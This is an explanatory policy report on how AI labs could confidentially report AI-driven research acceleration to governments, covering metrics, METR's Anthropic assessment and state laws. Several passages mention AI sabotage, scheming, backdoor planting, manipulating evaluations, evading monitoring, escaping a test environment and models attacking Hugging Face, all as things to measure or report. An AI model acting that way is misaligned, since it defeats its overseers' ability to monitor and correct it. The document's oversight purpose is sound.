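# How AI labs could report research acceleration to governments in confidence

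## What is AI research acceleration, and how would a lab measure it?

AI research acceleration is the increase in an AI lab's rate of progress that comes from AI doing the research or helping people do it. Labs here are the few companies that develop the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their researchers now hand most of their coding and a growing part of their experiments to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Outsiders can't easily tell how much faster this makes a lab, because the evidence is in its work logs, payroll and computing bills, and much of it would be useful to a competitor. One proposed solution is confidential reporting, in which each lab would give its figures to a public body that promises to keep them from rivals, investors and foreign states.

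A lab can express the speed-up as an acceleration multiplier, which is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. A value of 2 means that the lab makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps an index of model capability on which the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it. That is a multiplier of nearly 1.9 (Epoch AI puts the acceleration at 90%). The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and these could explain it even if AI did none of the research. AI's contribution to a speed-up therefore has to be estimated separately. The evaluation group METR estimated both in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).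 It put the multiplier at about 2 and, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

### Where AI enters the research

AI research is a cycle. Researchers come up with an idea, such as a better way to train a model, then write the code and gather the data to test it. They run the test on a cluster of chips, watching for failures, then work out what the result means and what to try next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI could be used at every stage, though there is much more evidence for some stages than for others.

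Acceleration is clearest in coding. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. To measure how well models run experiments with a fixed goal, Anthropic gives every new model the same exercise of speeding up code that trains a small AI model while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Models also help fix failed runs. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude took about two hours to trace the fault to an obscure debugging flag, which Anthropic estimates would ordinarily take two to three days of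 work. AI systems also already help analyse results by drawing charts and finding patterns across runs.

The evidence is weaker for research ideas, where people keep more of an advantage. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had started on an unproductive detour, gave various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the researcher had room to do better in every case, the test is good for tracking improvement between models but poor for comparing models with researchers.

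### Why a government would want early notice

The worry is a feedback loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds better systems (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). In the paper, whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on r, the returns to research effort. New advances get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and r compares the extra research labour from each advance with this growing difficulty. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at a steady pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1.

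Central estimates of r from the history of three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed at those levels after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Several things could slow it, including a shortage of compute (processing power) for experiments, training runs that last three months or more, and tasks that AI still can't do. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, which seems right because the estimates rest on limited data and a simplified model.

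There is a case for early notice even if the high estimates are wrong. Labs use new models internally before releasing them, so much of a speed-up could happen before any customer sees a product, while governments often take years to respond to a new technology. Resolving part of the uncertainty also requires the labs' own data, because a better estimate of r needs figures on how companies divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI workers. Anthropic says in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that automated research could amplify other dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

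### Share, productivity and progress

The share of the work that AI does, the productivity of the staff, and the rate of AI progress are different quantities that are easy to confuse. Anthropic reported that in 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of its code. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that their output was about 4 times what it would be without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR estimated the multiplier for actual model improvement at about 2.

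Some of the gap is arithmetic. Suppose that half of the work on a project becomes 10 times faster and the other half doesn't change. A project that used to take 1 unit of time now takes 0.5 for the untouched half and 0.05 for the other, so the whole becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times, faster. Making the first half infinitely fast would only raise this to 2. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

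$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it ran into a textbook case when Claude began producing code in bulk and human review became the slow step, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The formula has an awkward consequence for anyone watching from outside. Take s = 100. At a share of 90% the overall speed-up is about 9, and at 100% it is 100. A government that tracked only the share would see a modest last step from 90 to 100, and the pace of work would meanwhile have jumped elevenfold. Chan and colleagues warn of the same thing in words: automating the final bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically and barely move the metrics. (The formula is itself a simplification. It assumes that the steps follow one another and that the lab keeps doing the same mix of work, whereas cheap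 labour tempts people into jobs that they would otherwise have skipped.)

Productivity gains may not speed up overall progress by the same amount, because extra experiments need compute and extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* post (2026) reported fast growth in its researchers' code and experiments, but said overall progress probably won't grow as quickly.

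### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, in four groups according to how a lab would gather them.

| Group | Metric | What the lab would record |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. AI research evaluations | Scores on tests such as replicating a paper or picking a promising idea |
| | 2. Comparison with humans | Results of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams on research tasks |
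| | 3. Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that its monitoring catches |
| | 4. Misalignment evaluations | How readily models sabotage, scheme or cheat in tests |
| | 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance |
| Survey | 6. Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them |
| | 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run |
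| Operational | 8. Researcher time | Hours per activity, from time-tracking software |
| | 9. Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-produced work, by level of review |
| | 10. AI subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine the lab's research |
| Organisational | 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers |
| | 12. Distribution of compute | Compute per activity |
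| | 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending |
| | 14. AI permission lists | What AI may do, and with how much human approval |

The test scores at the top of the table are the easiest to get because labs like to advertise them, but they are becoming somewhat less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November update. A few of the other metrics matter more to a government.

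**Compute efficiency** is the yearly percentage reduction in the compute, counted in arithmetic operations, that a lab needs to reach a given score. Needing half as much as last year is a twofold improvement. This metric comes closest to the definition of acceleration, and it can be converted into a multiplier by comparing growth rates on a logarithmic scale. If a lab's efficiency used to double every year and now quadruples, the lab makes two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year, so its multiplier is 2. The metric leaves out any rise in the best attainable score, and it can't separate AI's contribution from that of better data or larger training runs. The lab may also need to train extra models solely to get a precise estimate.

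**Staff surveys** ask researchers what percentage speed-up AI tools give them on each task, how many hours a week the tools save, and whether AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Surveys cost little, but the answers are subjective, and people's sense of what counts as a big help shifts as they get used to the tools. It is unclear how far the answers should be trusted.

**AI use in high-stakes decisions** needs a different kind of survey, which a lab could attach to the sign-off for each major decision, such as scaling up a training run, dividing compute between teams, or deploying a model. Staff would tick what the AI did, such as generating the options, supplying analysis, drafting the memo, making a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, or flagging a risk that changed the outcome. They would then rate how crucial its involvement was and describe how they oversaw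 it. The lab first has to decide which decisions count, and researchers may want to understate how much they relied on the AI.

**Distribution of compute** is how much compute goes to each activity: the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (running models for the lab's own staff) and external deployment (running them for customers). The last two are the most useful to compare, because if internal use grows much faster than customer use, AI is probably taking on more of the research, although a year of weak sales would produce the same pattern. Labs already meter their compute closely, so their main task would be agreeing on categories.

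**Capital share** is simple accounting:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending (labour, compute and other costs)}} \times 100$$

If a lab spends $6 billion on research compute, $1.5 billion on staff and $0.5 billion on everything else, its capital share is 75%. That share should rise as AI takes over work from people. But it would also rise, to about 86%, if the lab doubled its compute spending for one large training run, even though AI would be doing no more of the research than before. The capital share is more useful alongside the distribution of compute, which separates training from inference.

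Chan and colleagues suggest that labs report four of the 14 metrics to governments in confidence: high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, distribution of compute and capital share. Under their proposal, the public might see only totals or averages across several labs. A subversion incident is a real case in which an AI system tried, for instance, to sabotage an experiment, plant a backdoor in production code or manipulate an evaluation. The lab would record how it discovered the incident, how severe it was, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had merely misunderstood its instructions. The count will be too low if some attempts go undetected.

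None of these four metrics measures the pace of AI progress. By the paper's classification, the compute and spending figures track how much of the research AI does, subversion incidents track how much oversight the lab needs, and the decision survey covers both automation and oversight. A government that collected only these could see a lab automating more of its research but could not calculate an acceleration multiplier. It would also need something like compute efficiency, and Chan, Winter and colleagues do include efficiency gains among the indicators for detecting the onset of an intelligence explosion.

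### What the labs already publish

In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also said it would bring in outside evaluators from several organisations to monitor such metrics.

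For the first measurement, Anthropic used an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated "AI collaborates" or higher, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) object in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can supervise, correct and approve the work without understanding it.

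Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the automation level. This method is easy to repeat, but because Anthropic's own model is grading how much of the work it does, the results would need an outside check before a government relied on them.

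One oversight system inspects agents' actions before they take effect. In August it blocked about one in every 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 actions. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 reach a human reviewer. A low blocking rate is hard to interpret, because well-behaved agents would produce one, but so would a monitor that misses bad actions. The compute measurement covers a single week, 13 to 20 July, and shows how compute was split between AI development and safety research. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training does, so the split is a poor guide to total effort on safety.

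OpenAI's headline number instead measures how long its agents run. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to a company figure quoted in Fortune (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent running time, added up across many agents running at once, for each eight-hour human day. Time spent on dead ends counts in full. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The amount of direction varies, and the newsletter The Rundown AI reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in. It also notes that OpenAI's success charts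 leave out uncertain outcomes.

OpenAI published a second set of measures on 18 November in another post, *Research acceleration* (2026), which groups them into inputs (agent use, agent use relative to labour costs, researchers' time), process (research activity, researchers' views) and outputs (code, experiments, a capability index). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents by then finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference systems. Several of the measures in OpenAI's second set closely resemble some of the 14 metrics. For instance, agent use relative to labour costs is similar to capital share, except that capital share also counts the compute for training and experiments.

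Anthropic grades tasks by who leads them, while OpenAI counts hours of running time, so a reader can't meaningfully compare, add or average their figures. An agency that wanted an industry-wide figure would have to impose common definitions first.

Neither set of metrics comes with values that would trigger limits, as Bodkin and colleagues observed in October. Anthropic does have a threshold for pace in a separate document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Chan and colleagues quote: compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, a multiplier of 2 against that baseline. But no value of the September measurements would trigger it. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and neither September set includes it.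 Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives the company's own loss curve and three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

### What "confidential" can mean

If a government asked labs for unpublished figures, it would presumably offer to treat each lab's periodic filing as confidential. "Confidential" can cover three separate promises.

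The collecting agency, meaning the public body that receives the filings, might restrict the data to a few named officials, or might share it with contractors, other departments, legislators and courts. The agency can also bind itself to a statistical purpose, which means that it uses the data to describe the labs as a group and never to make a decision about one of them. Finally, the agency may be allowed to publish a lab's own answers, only aggregates, or nothing at all.

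An agency can keep one of these promises and still give a lab none of the protection the others offer. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to redact, so METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of the published assessment. An agency could keep a filing secret from every outsider and still use it to order a halt to a training run. Officials who used the data only for statistics could still reveal a lab's figure by publishing a total. If only two labs had reported, each could subtract its own number from the total to find the other's.

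## Which of these figures would give away competitive secrets?

Some of these figures would be very useful to a rival lab, most clearly those on compute, while others would be almost useless. Suppose a filing showed that a lab had raised the share of its chips doing pre-training (the first stage of training a new model) from 20% to 50% within one quarter. Chan and colleagues note that pre-training takes months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations, so a rival who saw the filing could expect a large new model long before any announcement. If the filing also gave total compute, the rival could estimate the size of the training run. A rival could also use a shift towards experiments or later stages of training to guess where the lab expects its next gains. Many labs stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure for the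 systems it covers.

Efficiency gains show how good a lab's research is. Suppose one lab reports that it now reaches a fixed score with a tenth of last year's compute. A competitor that sees this figure and still needs a third learns that it has probably missed improvements worth a factor of about 3. It doesn't know what they are, but it knows they are worth looking for, and it may start by trying to hire someone familiar with them. A breakdown by training stage would narrow the search a good deal.

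An acceleration multiplier on its own would not reveal a lab's techniques. It compares a lab's pace with its own earlier pace, so a multiplier of 2 could come from the leading lab or from one that had a slow previous year. Combined with public benchmark scores, though, it would help a rival see which lab is pulling ahead.

A reader can also work backwards from the multiplier, as Ajeya Cotra of METR does for Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency, which means that their growth rates add up. Call these rates $g_C$ and $g_S$. If overall progress doubles while compute grows no faster than before, the new rate of software progress, $g_S'$, follows from

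$$g_C + g_S' = 2(g_C + g_S), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{g_S'}{g_S} = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_S}$$

Software progress must then be 3 times as fast if compute used to contribute as much as software, or 2.5 times as fast if compute contributed half as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and only labour gets a boost, the labour boost must be the square of the gain in software progress, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

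Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and each step depends on an assumed model. Kwa (2026), also of METR, made a similar estimate from Anthropic's published figure of 8 times as much merged code. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree. A rival could use estimates like these to learn roughly how much a competitor gets out of its AI workforce, but would still have to find out how the competitor does it.

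### How sensitive is each metric?

Chan and colleagues give each of their 14 metrics a sensitivity rating and a reason for it.

| Metric | Sensitivity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes decisions | High | Shows internal decision-making and strategy |
| Distribution of compute | High | Shows resources relative to competitors, and research productivity |
| Oversight retrospectives | Moderate to high | Could expose poor oversight and raise safety concerns |
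| AI subversion incidents | Moderate to high | Could damage confidence in products and expose specific vulnerabilities |
| Headcount | Moderate to high | Salaries invite criticism, and staff targets could show research strategy |
| AI permission lists | Moderate to high | Could expose security practices and weak points |
| Capital share | Moderate | Shows the structure of spending, but no capabilities or techniques |
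| Comparison with humans | Low to moderate | Could undercut the marketing of AI agents, or alarm the public |
| Oversight red-teaming | Low to moderate | Detailed results could show ways to attack |
| Misalignment evaluations | Low to moderate | Bad scores would reflect poorly on products |
| Compute efficiency | Low to moderate | Leaders may advertise it, but laggards may not want to show their standing |
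| Researcher time | Low to moderate | Fine detail could show priorities or weaknesses, and staff may object to tracking |
| AI research evaluations | Low | Labs with strong results publish them anyway |
| Staff views | Low | Answers are subjective and of little use to a competitor |

The ratings combine several kinds of harm. A count of defects in AI-written code would embarrass a lab without helping anyone else build a better model. A description of how an agent got past the monitoring is a security problem, whoever reads it. A government may well want to protect only the description, so a single "sensitive" label would be too crude for a filing.

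The risk also depends on how much detail a lab reports. Reporting only that AI can't change production code without approval is fairly harmless, but the full permission list would help someone understand the lab's defences. Both metrics rated "high" are among the four that Chan and colleagues want governments to collect in confidence, which makes sense because labs are unlikely to publish them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

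METR's November assessment is a practical test of these ratings, because Anthropic had to decide what outsiders could read. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR passage that also lists metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success), Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

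METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access went beyond what METR had expected, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Anthropic had published a one-week version of that split in September, so it evidently didn't consider all such figures secret.

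Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The published part of the case is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores since October 2025 have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models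 are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is close to Cotra's estimate of 10, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

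METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Readers of the public report could see the following:

| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic redacted |
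|---|---|---|
| How fast is progress? | AECI scores, including those of unreleased models | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much is due to AI? | The estimate of about 80%, staff polls and some interview remarks | The main reasons for the estimate |
| What happens next? | Early signs that AI could soon make important contributions to training on its own | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

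Anthropic said it redacted the confidential details because they "could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded on X that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them on commercial grounds, saying competitors could use the details to speed up their own research. That is plausible for the bottlenecks, because a lab that knew what was and wasn't holding a competitor back could avoid months of wasted effort.

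The redactions mostly fit the ratings. The exception is compute efficiency, whose sensitivity Chan and colleagues rate as low to moderate because they expect leading labs to want to advertise it. Anthropic, a leading lab, redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress, which is largely what compute efficiency measures, though those estimates may have been far more detailed than the yearly percentage that Chan and colleagues have in mind. A collecting agency should still probably treat efficiency as highly sensitive, which is awkward because it is also the metric from which the agency could most directly calculate a multiplier.

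### A conclusion without its evidence

METR was free to state its main conclusions but could not share most of its best evidence. An outsider with only the AECI analysis can defend almost any figure from 1.1 (hardly an acceleration) to 2.9. METR had more evidence when it settled on about 2, and it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

Access to the data wouldn't have settled the question either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. The public is therefore missing the arguments about how to interpret the numbers, as well as the numbers themselves. A second team with the same files might have arrived at 1.5.

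A government that published only a multiplier would be asking for the same kind of trust. It could copy one useful rule from METR, which secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An agency with a legal right to the data would have less reason to fear losing access.

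### Who would gain from a leak?

Rival labs would want the efficiency estimates, bottlenecks and forecasts that Anthropic redacted. They would also want the distribution of compute, for the reasons above. They would have little use for the incident reports, except perhaps to win customers from the lab that reported them.

A foreign intelligence service would want the same research details for its own country's developers. Permission lists and records of how monitoring catches misbehaving agents could also help it break in. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, already urges US agencies to counter threats to American AI companies and to help set security guidelines against the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A central store of filings would be another target because it would hold several labs' information in one place.

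Litigants would look for evidence of what a lab knew and when. Someone harmed by an AI system could use records of earlier subversion incidents, or a sign-off form showing that people went ahead after an AI had flagged a risk. A shareholder would look for a gap between a lab's public statements and its private figures. Such gaps are possible even where a company publishes a good deal. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

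Investors could profit from a leaked report without any technical detail if it gave an acceleration multiplier, showed a fall in the share of compute that serves customers, or revealed that a lab was about to cross one of its own thresholds.

In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a US company files to register shares for public sale, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for meeting this threshold. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

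METR's assessment came out on 5 November, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the estimate to a general audience the same day. A day later Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

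The official position changed from "may imminently" to "has" in about a week. Anyone who had seen the underlying figures in October could have largely anticipated the change. Anthropic's shares weren't yet trading publicly, so there was no market price to show how much the news was worth, or even whether it would have pushed the shares up or down. Faster research should bring better products sooner, but it may also bring new safety costs and government limits. A trader with advance notice could profit either way. Because an expectation is enough to meet the threshold, a filing that contained a lab's forecasts would be more valuable to a trader than one that covered only the previous quarter.

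### The case for publication

Some of this information could be public. IFP's August 2026 report recommends that companies and industry bodies publicly share information about trends and risks in research automation, and that Congress require transparency about risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections and the specifications for how models should behave. The report responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to slow, or "pace", automated AI development. IFP says policymakers are poorly equipped to measure the pace of change and need more than open letters and companies' private studies.

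Commercial secrecy is a weak objection to most of the proposed law. A lab can describe how it manages risk, or report that an agent escaped a test environment, without giving away how it trains its models. It may need to hold back details of a vulnerability until it has fixed the problem.

Information about trends is harder to judge, but the METR assessment suggests that labs could publish more of it than they do. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August, while Anthropic's own benchmarking did. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics, but attributed it to reasoning models. One problem is that outsiders usually see only released models. Mowshowitz points out that, from these alone, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and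 that the pace hadn't otherwise changed. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder to maintain. Anthropic let METR publish those scores, so at least one lab has judged this disclosure acceptable. If every lab published such scores, along with the date on which each model became available to most of its staff, the public could measure the pace much better without learning any training methods.

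The same argument doesn't work for compute allocation or algorithmic gains. A lab that voluntarily published those figures would help competitors that didn't, and IFP itself says that policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies. A law requiring every American lab to publish them would address that unfairness among American labs, but developers abroad could still read the figures.

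METR has published its own plan, *A proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks*. Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own views. This would bring in scientists who don't gain from faster development, and it would let people tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. It would also help the labs learn from one another. Cotra says that labs learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish, because detailed private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult.

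That last benefit is hard to claim for the acceleration figures, because Anthropic redacted its evidence so that other labs would not learn from it. Cotra is thinking of alignment training and monitoring, where everyone benefits if a competitor copies what works. If a competitor copies a way to do research faster, the whole industry speeds up. Her case is therefore much stronger for the oversight metrics than for compute or efficiency. She also accepts that investigators will have to redact some intellectual property. When METR investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

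Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, considers a far more radical proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under its proposed deal between the United States and China, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. A confidential filing would then have few secrets left to protect. But the proposal depends on both countries having agreed to regulate frontier AI together and stop racing, so it offers little help to an agency that has to collect figures while the race is still on.

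Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in METR's assessment, but accepts them if there would otherwise have been no report. He also wants Congress to see the full version and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could get the missing evidence to legislators, but only once and for one company, whereas regular filings would let officials compare several labs and track changes at each one every quarter.

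## What must labs already report to governments about their internal use of AI?

Governments currently require labs to report very little about research acceleration. California requires the largest labs to summarize, in confidence and normally every three months, any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models. New York will have a similar rule from January 2027, and the European Union can demand internal documents from labs that sell models there. None of these laws requires labs to report an acceleration multiplier. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing mandatory schemes either don't adequately cover AI research inside the labs or don't specify which indicators to report.

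### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main reporting duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started training a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models. It must do this every three months unless it tells the office in writing that it will follow another "reasonable schedule".

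The lab decides most of what goes into the summary. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user. Faster research is not on this list, so a lab whose rate of progress doubled in one quarter would have a reason to mention it only if its own assessment linked this to one of these harms. The act requires a summary of *any* assessment, but does not specify how many assessments a lab must carry out or which figures they should contain.

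An acceleration figure can acquire legal force indirectly. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it manages risks from internal use, and can be fined for not following it. If a lab's framework included a threshold for the pace of progress, the lab would be legally bound to do what it had promised at that threshold. That obligation gives a cautious lawyer a reason to leave the threshold out or word it vaguely.

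Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know", and the public can't obtain them through a records request. The legislature's stated reason is that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Other clauses protect trade secrets. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), a single late round of amendments made the internal-use assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The act does not limit the summaries to statistical use, so nothing in its text stops the state from using one against the lab that sent it.

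Labs must separately report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death caused by loss of control. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This resembles the subversion incidents in Chan and colleagues' list of metrics. The state may pass incident reports to legislators, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies, but CalMatters (2025) reports that it may still redact what companies describe as trade secrets. The clause that permits this sharing also covers whistleblower reports but does not list the internal-use summaries.

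From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Neither report has to cover the internal-use summaries. California therefore receives a regular confidential filing from each large lab, but it isn't required to produce any industry-wide figure from them.

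Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. If each missing summary counted as one violation, a lab that skipped all four quarterly summaries in a year would owe at most $4 million.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) will work in much the same way, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no lab has had to file under it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which bring it closer to California's law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

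Labs will report to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California use the same definition of catastrophic risk and that the office will have two reporting channels. One is for critical safety incidents, and the other lets large developers submit summaries of their internal-use risk assessments in confidence, as in California.

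New York is stricter in other respects. Labs must report an incident within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, and a large developer must file a statement of its identity and ownership before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Large developers also share the cost of running the disclosure scheme. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

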